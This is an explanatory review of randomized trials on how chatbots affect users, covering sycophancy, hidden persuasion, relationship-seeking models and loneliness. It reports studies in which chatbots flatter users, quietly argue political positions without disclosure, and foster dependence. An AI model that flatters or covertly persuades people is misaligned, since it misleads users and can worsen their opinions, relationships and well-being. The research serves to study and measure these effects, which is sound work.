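*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots, but brief conversations with them made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to consider themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

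Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They seem to have judged bias largely by whether the chatbot agreed with them. They enjoyed the chatbot's validation, but its one-sided facts were what made their opinions more extreme. A user who has learned to ignore compliments could therefore still be influenced by one-sided facts without noticing.

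Political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so greater certainty isn't always overconfidence. The chatbots may also have flattered participants more than they would in everyday use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the study by Rathje and colleagues, and that only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

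### Flattering advice or no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that the other experiments lacked. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

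The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with a 29 percentage point higher chance of bringing up an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had no chat. They would have ended up further apart if the slant had pushed them further the way they were already leaning. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected them to end up further apart.

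Slanted advice still contains information. The ordinary chatbot improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 SD on questions with a correct answer. Participants became more confident on these questions and on matters of preference, where nobody could check whether they had chosen better.

Users may also have allowed for the slant. If someone knows that a chatbot tends to agree with her, she can give its agreement less weight and pay more attention when it raises a problem. People who used AI at least weekly moved further away from their initial leaning than people who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches this. (They may differ in other ways too.)

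The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people less than the ordinary one did, so people were still susceptible to flattery. But it did not leave them further apart than having no chat at all. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot.

These results are compatible with what happened in the quarrels. Someone deciding how to invest has little pride at stake and can use new facts, whereas someone in a quarrel already knows more than the chatbot about what happened and has a reason to want a particular answer. Conlon and Schwardmann observed actual choices, which is an advantage over asking about intentions, but they didn't study personal choices such as whether to apologize to a friend.

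Extra flattery did not increase approval in another recent experiment either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's usual behaviour with versions told to prioritize accuracy, be mildly sycophantic or be strongly sycophantic. They first tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a user kept pushing back. The accuracy-focused version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

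The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others get feedback on emails from one of them. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. People seem to dislike contradiction more than they like extra praise, at least when the ordinary chatbot is already fairly agreeable.

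People's dissatisfaction with the accurate version may have been sincere and still a poor guide to its value. Discussing policy with it made them more likely to lose confidence in their opinions, which is unpleasant but sometimes warranted. However, it didn't lead to measurably better emails, so they lost little in that task by preferring a more pleasant assistant.

People can recognize heavy flattery when researchers ask them about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. Users also complained that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it too flattering. But someone can notice that a chatbot agrees with everything and still become more confident that she was right, because she may think it happened to be correct in this case.

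### Influence that people don't notice

A chatbot can also influence users without flattering them or openly arguing with them. The early evidence came from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of writing with AI, notes that people were often unaware of the influence.

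Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't seem to help much, as the experiment with labelled replies to imagined disputes showed. Readers can't tell from such a label which way the text leans. More specific warnings may work better. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites research by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief AI literacy intervention helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. It also cites work by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which language models that seemed politically biased were less persuasive. It is less clear whether a warning would help people using a writing assistant, because its suggestions become part of their own text.

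Velez and colleagues tested hidden influence under conditions much closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

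| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, though the shift on the full three-question measure was just statistically significant. An effect this size could matter in a close election, but it is tiny for an individual user. It is a reason not to assume that a chatbot she talks to every day must be changing her opinions without her noticing.

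One reason for the small effect is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Low exposure is only part of the explanation, because the estimated shift was still only 0.07 SD among people who received the arguments because of their assignment. A passing remark is probably less convincing than a conversation devoted to the subject. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden condition, compared with 212 in the open one.

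A chatbot's hidden slant had more effect when people were already discussing the subject. In the third week of ordinary use, before the main trial began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media. Some used a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and others used one that gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD, and a shift of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. People who seldom mentioned basic income gave the chatbot few chances to influence their views on it, but someone who talks about her marriage every evening would not have that protection.

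As a group, people detected the hidden arguments, but only slightly. On five-point scales, the hidden-argument group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for feeling biased. The first difference is also 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the hidden-argument group would give a higher persuasion rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the open conversation, the figure is 86%.

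The 54% understates how well people detected the hidden arguments, because many in the hidden-argument group had none to detect. Being assigned to that group raised the share of people who received the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If only those people noticed anything, their ratings differed by about 0.25 SD, which raises the 54% to 57%. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which ordinary users would have less reason to expect.

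People in the hidden-argument group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, but they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The chatbot was arguing against their opinions, and people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues were quick to see bias in chatbots that disagreed with them. A chatbot that quietly pushed people further towards views they already held might have attracted even less suspicion.

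## Trials that give people a chatbot for weeks

Researchers have also given people chatbots for weeks to see whether the conversations leave them better off. In most of these trials so far, people liked the chatbot but got little or no measurable benefit from it. In the largest trial, chatbot users ended up worse off than people who carried on as usual. In two trials, however, people's preferences matched their results.

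### A month of personal conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half, the control group, carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants. After the 28 days, the first group was lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. They also rated their conversations as pleasant, and more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

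In the trial's *Questionnaire*, people who had talked to AI about personal matters rated those conversations from 0 (very unpleasant) to 10 (very pleasant). Osmonbekov writes that participants thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human, but the questionnaire has no question about that or about whether the conversations had helped. The ratings therefore don't show that anyone misjudged the effect. Someone who gave a 9 may just have enjoyed the conversations, and she would be mistaken only if she took her enjoyment as a sign that AI was making her less lonely.

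The researchers also asked how much people would have to be paid to give up AI for a week. This comes closer to measuring perceived benefit, because people have to imagine going without it. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues noted that the sum might rise even if well-being did not. A high sum would also be hard to interpret because the question covered every use of AI, and someone might ask for a lot mainly because she didn't want to write her own reports for a week.

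*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's entry in a public registry, set out two pairs of opposing predictions. Putting worries into words and getting a sympathetic answer could make people feel better, or going over the same worries every day could make them brood. AI could help people cope and so strengthen their friendships, or it could replace friends. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Because the researchers had specified their outcomes in the registry, they had little room to pick out the worst-looking measures afterwards.

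Participants could keep the conversations as short as they liked, so if talking to AI led to more dinners alone, it probably did so by changing what people felt like doing rather than by taking up their evenings. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave someone a little less inclined to call a friend or go out.

The trial could detect an average harm too small for participants to notice. The researchers planned to finish with about 4,000 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD. At that difference, the average person in the AI group would be lonelier than 52% of the control group. A user trying to detect it by alternating days with and without AI would need almost 24 years, if her loneliness varied as much from day to day as it does between people. The true effects may be larger.

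Participants knew what the researchers had asked them to do, so those who expected AI to help would tend to report less loneliness at the end, hiding some of the harm, while those who expected it to hurt would tend to report more. Paying attention to their feelings for a month could also lead people to report more loneliness without being any lonelier. This is less of a concern for the number of dinners they ate alone, though they counted those from memory too.

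The researchers also assigned the conversations, and they offered participants who were unfamiliar with AI a short video showing how to chat with it. People who use a chatbot because they want to talk may get more out of it than people who use it because they agreed to. And since no group spent the month writing about personal matters in a diary, it isn't clear whether the harm came from using AI or from dwelling on problems every day.

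The researchers didn't check whether people followed the instructions. Participants kept their own tally of days and reported the total at the end, and the researchers never saw the conversations. However, non-compliance shrinks the difference between the groups but cannot create one, because the main analysis compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, whether or not they complied (intention to treat). If half the AI group ignored the request and the other half became 0.2 SD lonelier, the group's average loneliness would rise by 0.1 SD. People in the control group who confided in AI anyway would also shrink the difference.

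The result also fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that regular users who gave up AI became less lonely.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addictions such as gambling, people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. A chatbot user who judges by results could easily confuse the two, because missing the chatbot between conversations feels like evidence that it is good for her.

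Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the two come apart with chatbots that try to form a relationship with their users. They needed versions of one chatbot that differed in this respect and as little as possible in others. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose inner workings Meta has made available. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. From thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and detached, the researchers trained a second list of numbers, called a steering vector. If h is the model's own list at a certain layer and v is the steering vector, the altered model carries on with

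h′ = h + λv.

The higher λ is, the warmer the replies. Participants used one of five versions, from λ = −1 (the most detached) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers also scored 100 models and found that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the study's model at λ = 0.28.

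Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the chatbot versions for four weeks and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half discussed UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions about a month later.

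The table shows average differences over the month. All are in points on scales from 0 to 100, except emotional health, which combines questions on well-being, depression, anxiety and some aspects of loneliness. An asterisk marks differences that chance could easily explain.

| | Relationship-seeking versions compared with detached ones | Personal topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
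| How likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 SD* | −0.06 SD |

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people grew slightly bored with the relationship-seeking versions and came to enjoy the detached ones more. A company that tests its chatbots in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking one a month later.

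Wanting didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Sadness increased over the month in every group, but fastest among users of the relationship-seeking versions, who scored 6 points higher on average. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting more to the ending than to a steadily growing attachment. Meanwhile, people felt less understood each week.

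Since people may not report attachment accurately, the researchers also let them choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. In the month-long trial, 44% chose to. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in the single-conversation trial, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Goodbyes were also common among users of the most detached version, so relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more overall.

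Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because 25% would show the same pattern if both ratings drifted at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a detached one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11.

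None of this came with better emotional or social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a small benefit or harm is unlikely. Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so to judge whether a month of use was better than hardly any, the researchers had to compare their two trials. People who discussed personal topics for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the chatbot once (a difference of 0.01 SD), while those who discussed politics did 0.09 SD better. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the 0.09 SD difference might only reflect the sort of person who signs up for a month of daily sessions.

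The estimate for personal topics ranges from 0.04 SD worse to 0.07 SD better, so it is compatible with the French trial if the harm there was very small.

Participants' helpfulness ratings matched the chatbot's effects better than their other opinions did. They rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, and those versions did them no more good. They also rated personal conversations less helpful than political ones, and emotional health was slightly worse in the group that had personal conversations. Their ratings of how likeable the chatbot was and whether they wanted more such conversations favored the personal ones. These are only two comparisons, though, and "helpful" may mean something different when a chatbot is supplying arguments about taxes.

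Using a relationship-seeking version also led people to place the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although the average user still thought of it more as a tool. This difference was there after the first week and didn't grow significantly. By the end of the month, they were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious (5 points), a change that did not appear after a single conversation. If beliefs like these affect what users count as help, a chatbot can change the standard they use to judge it.

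Memory mattered much less than the interviews with people who had AI partners suggest. Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory had little effect on how much they liked it and none on their emotional health. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version were more likely to think it remembered them.

### Three weeks of flattery

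Making the chatbot more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, so the trial by Kirk and colleagues can't entirely separate warmth from flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, gave every chatbot the same instructions about tone and varied only its response to users' views. A sycophantic version of GPT-4o supported those views. A neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. Two of the five studies also included a version that challenged the user.

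In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem. They considered understanding and reassurance much more important from someone close to them than from AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but valued information about equally from both. In the second study, another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for understanding (by 0.54 SD) and reassurance (by 0.73 SD), but not for information. Sycophantic AI thus seemed to supply the support that people mainly look for in friends and family.

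In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to have to work harder to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). This might make them less likely to call someone about the problem, but the study measured only expectations.

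The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version or to a control group without a chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood than users of the neutral version. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. This means a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral version about 56% of the time.

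The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. But the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers' analysis suggests that this smaller gap explains some of that group's lower satisfaction. To check whether flattery turns people against those they are in conflict with, the researchers ran an extra study of 1,099 people. A single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

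A user who finds the chatbot helpful and her friends a little disappointing could easily draw the wrong conclusion and decide to talk to the chatbot more and to her friends less. Nothing in her experience suggests that the chatbot might be contributing to the disappointment. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to people close to them.

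The researchers also report the difference in social satisfaction between two chatbot groups, sycophantic and neutral, and the control group answered only the first and last surveys. Sycophantic AI may have lowered people's satisfaction, or neutral AI may have raised it. The same limitation may explain why Fréget and colleagues found more dinners alone while Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others. If both kinds of chatbot kept people at home equally, comparing them would not reveal it.

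One advantage of comparing chatbots with each other is that participants need not know what the researchers are varying. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, did not tell people which version they had. This kind of blinding is impossible when a trial compares having a chatbot with having none, because participants know whether they have one.

The fourth study probably shows flattery at its most harmful, because the researchers chose topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Even so, they found no difference in general mood between the versions, and flattery didn't make people see themselves as better than average. Although the researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance, it was one of several exploratory measures, so that result needs repeating.

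This trial also shows that helpfulness ratings are not always a good guide. Participants found an agreeable chatbot more helpful, but none of the measured outcomes improved. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants did not find a friendlier chatbot more helpful. Perhaps users can tell friendliness from help more easily than they can tell agreement from help, because someone who is told her plan is sound has, as far as she knows, received useful advice.

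### Choosing between styles

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the agreeable version mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. So those who chose the agreeable version didn't seem to confuse agreement with good advice, and many of them knew that they wanted company from the conversation.

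Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found no significant preference for extra flattery. Two differences from Ibrahim and colleagues' study may explain this. Those experiments were about decisions, policy questions and emails, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants discussed their own problems. They also compared flattery with ordinary chatbots, which are already fairly agreeable, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed the agreeable language from their neutral version. All three results make sense if people like a moderate amount of validation. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern for relationship-seeking: people liked λ = 0.5 best, and the most effusive version put them off.

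Participants chose between the versions after three exchanges with each, and they were not the people who used a chatbot for three weeks. It would be useful to know whether people who had used both styles for weeks would still choose flattery. They would know more about how each style feels, but they might be no better at noticing how the chatbot had changed their opinion of their friends.

### Advice, voices and word games

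Other trials have found few effects. In the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, Fang and colleagues had 981 people exchange more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned people to type or to talk with a chatbot that had a neutral or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions made a significant difference to how lonely people were or how much they socialized.

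However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. If time spent with a chatbot reflects how much people value it, those who valued it most were doing worst. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. For example, someone whose flatmates are away for a month will be lonelier and will also have more free evenings to spend with a chatbot. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

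People also show that they value a chatbot by following its advice. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. About three quarters of the people who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, they were no better off than people who had only chatted casually with it. The advice may still have been sensible, because a single conversation about a career would have to be very good to raise someone's well-being within three weeks.

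The 21-day trial that compared Replika with word games comes closest to a direct test, because the researchers asked people what effect the daily task was having on them. Talking to Replika made no significant difference to participants' social lives, but those who saw it as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships. Some of them may have credited Replika with effects it didn't have. Alternatively, Replika may have helped some of them and harmed others, with these effects cancelling out in the average.

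### When preferences and results agree

According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, which the researchers had designed to be as supportive as relationship research recommends. Others texted a randomly selected first-year student, and the rest wrote a brief journal entry.

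Texting either the chatbot Sam or another student relieved negative moods straight away. But PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely after two weeks, and that those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal. After the study, the students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) adds that the chatbot users were less likely to, and the journal writers least likely.

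As a group, these students tended to continue with what had worked, although each had tried only one of the three activities and so could not compare them. But chatbot users were more likely to continue than journal writers even though they were no less lonely, perhaps because of the immediate relief. A student texting another student may also carry on even if it does her no good, because she feels that stopping would let someone down.

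Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to reciprocate when their partner was a person, and Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. If so, a user who judges a chatbot by how well it cares for her overlooks whether she is giving support too.

In the other trial, the chatbot itself helped people. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, a therapy chatbot the researchers had built, for four weeks, while the rest went on a waiting list. Therabot's users rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with human therapists, and their symptoms improved more than those of the waiting-list group. On average,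 depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points without it.

These users were right to think well of Therabot, but a user who credited it with all of her improvement would have overestimated its effect. The waiting-list group improved by 2.6 points, compared with 6.1 for Therabot users, which suggests that about 43% of the users' improvement would have happened anyway. The true share may be higher, because people on a waiting list sometimes put off looking for other help.

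Therabot is easier to judge than the chatbots in the other trials because its users had a definite problem, used a treatment designed for it, and improved substantially. An average user of a general-purpose chatbot has less room to improve, and Kirk and colleagues note that their results may not apply to AI trained for therapy.

### Opinions beside outcomes

The table sets what people said or did about the chatbot next to what the researchers measured.

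| Trial | Design | What users said or did | What researchers measured | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days of personal conversations, or AI use as usual | Found the conversations pleasant | More loneliness and depression, less life satisfaction | No, if pleasant means beneficial |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks with relationship-seeking or detached versions | Found the first kind more engaging, but no more helpful | No difference in emotional or social health | On helpfulness, yes |
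| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks with sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Found sycophantic AI more helpful than neutral AI | Lower satisfaction with social life | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks with different voices and topics | Some chose to use the chatbot much more | Worse outcomes among those who used it more | Unclear, because people chose how much to use it |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, with or without personal advice | Mostly followed the advice | No lasting gain in well-being | No |
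| Li and colleagues | Two weeks of texting a chatbot, texting a student or keeping a journal | Were likeliest to keep texting a student | Less loneliness only with a student | Mostly |
| Heinz and colleagues | Four weeks with Therabot, or a waiting list | Rated it about as highly as a human therapist | Larger fall in symptoms | Yes |

How accurate users appear depends on which of their opinions is compared with the outcome. The first five rows show that enjoyment, use and willingness to follow advice are poor substitutes for asking people whether they are better off than they would have been without the chatbot, which hardly any of these researchers did. None of these rows shows that people believed something false about their own loneliness or mood.

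The agreement in the last two rows is also between groups, so it doesn't show that the people who praised Therabot were the ones it had helped. Similarly, the disagreement in the other rows doesn't rule out that individual users could tell whether the chatbot was good for them. Fréget and colleagues may already have the data for a better test, because they planned to estimate AI's effects separately by loneliness, relationship status, sex and age. If the groups that AI harmed most also found their conversations least pleasant, users' feelings give some indication of who is at risk, even though the average user enjoyed the conversations. If the ratings are equally high in every group, as trainees' praise often was in the job-training experiments, they give very little indication of who is at risk.

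## Trials that take the chatbot away

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly measure the effects of taking up a new habit. But someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years has to decide whether to continue. By now she may ask it things she used to ask her sister, and her sister may have stopped expecting the calls. Newcomers in a four-week trial have had little time to make such changes. To study established users, researchers can pay a randomly chosen group of them to stop, a method called deactivation. Zhao and colleagues say researchers will increasingly need this method because people who have never used AI are becoming scarce.

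Deactivation also lets daily users compare evenings with and without a chatbot, which they otherwise can't do. But deactivation trials are better evidence about whether to stop using a chatbot than about whether it was a mistake to start. A person who stops has to cope with losing the chatbot, and a friendship that lapsed while she was using it may take longer than two weeks to revive.

### A fortnight without AI assistants

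From May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a trial with 625 Americans who had been using ChatGPT for at least a month and used it for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and a fifth said they never used AI socially. The researchers randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on their phone, but it could not detect use of other assistants on the phone. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

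The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | Narrowly not |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 SD | Yes |

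The reported test statistics are consistent with a true reduction in loneliness of 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the trial. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, a trial this precise would miss it about four times in ten. The follow-up estimate is even less certain, so the rise in the estimate from 0.10 to 0.16 SD doesn't show that the benefit grew.

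The groups differed more and more over the fortnight in how many people they dealt with each day and how much time they spent socializing. In an exploratory analysis, changes in social time and satisfaction after one week accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. This fits the idea that people who can't ask a chatbot ask other people instead, though the researchers did not assign the extra contact at random.

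Giving up AI had no significant effect on participants' emotional state, so a participant who judged the two weeks by her mood would probably have concluded that AI made no difference to her, even if she had become slightly less lonely.

People benefited more from stopping if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they spent more time on it each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways. In either case, a user who spends only twenty minutes a day on ChatGPT may be wrong to assume that she would gain little from stopping.

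### What participants noticed

At the end, people in the fourteen-day group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. A language model helped sort the answers.

| Description of social interactions | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Improved | 41.5% |
| Little or no change | 42.3% |
| Worse or mixed | 8.8% |

In 18.8% of responses, people said they had sought more interaction, and in 7.7% they said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Others mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

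As a group, these people leaned in the right direction. Reports of improvement outnumbered reports of worse or mixed interactions by almost five to one, and the fourteen-day group did have more contact than the one-day group. Many of them had presumably not thought of ChatGPT as affecting their social lives, since they used it for work and errands. But their answers don't show which individuals were right, because none of them could compare the fortnight with how it would otherwise have gone. A woman who saw more of her friends in June may have done so because term had ended, and would have seen them just as much with ChatGPT. Another may have noticed no change because her sister's absence that fortnight offset the extra contact she gained by giving up ChatGPT.

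Zhao and colleagues report these percentages only for the fourteen-day group. If 30% of the one-day group would also have described an improvement, for example, giving up AI would account for only about 12 of the 41.5 points.

Researchers could test whether participants' reports reflected differences in benefit between groups by comparing the answers of people with newer and older accounts in both arms of the trial. People with older accounts benefited more from stopping, so they should also have described improvements more often if participants could tell whether they were benefiting.

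### Dropout, money and expectations

Of the fourteen-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. This could make stopping look better than it is. For example, if the extra people who left the one-day group were too busy with friends to answer the survey, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole. To produce the entire 0.10 SD difference, the extra dropouts would need to have been doing about 0.7 SD better than those who stayed, a large gap. But a gap of less than 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result compatible with chance. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropout, although reweighting can only correct for measured characteristics.

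The difference in payment probably explains much of the unequal dropout. Participants who complied received $80 in the fourteen-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group. The extra $74 might also have affected the results by paying for a few evenings out or making people more eager to give the researchers a good result.

Participants knew how long they had given up AI for, so those who believed that screens keep people apart might have reported more contact because they expected it. The results count somewhat against this explanation, because people who expected to benefit from a break would presumably also have reported better moods, and participants didn't. OpenAI helped to pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not reflect well on its product.

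The trial included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most. Someone who depends on a chatbot to write in a second language, or who talks to one at night because nobody else is awake, might refuse the offer and might also be worse off without the chatbot. The average effect of stopping for all regular users could be smaller than 0.10 SD, or even in the opposite direction.

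### What social media researchers learned

The design comes from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) reports two trials with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers paid one group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and a control group $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups took part in a study of giving up social media, they differed only in how long they stopped and how much they earned.

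Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, but this result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The trial by Zhao and colleagues was far too small to detect effects of this size reliably, so they could have missed a small effect of AI on mood.

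Phone records showed that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones, because other apps took up about three quarters of the difference. Those who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps. In a four-week Facebook trial that some of the same economists published in 2020, participants reported a larger shift to life offline. The extra socializing in the AI trial was also self-reported, so it may be somewhat exaggerated.

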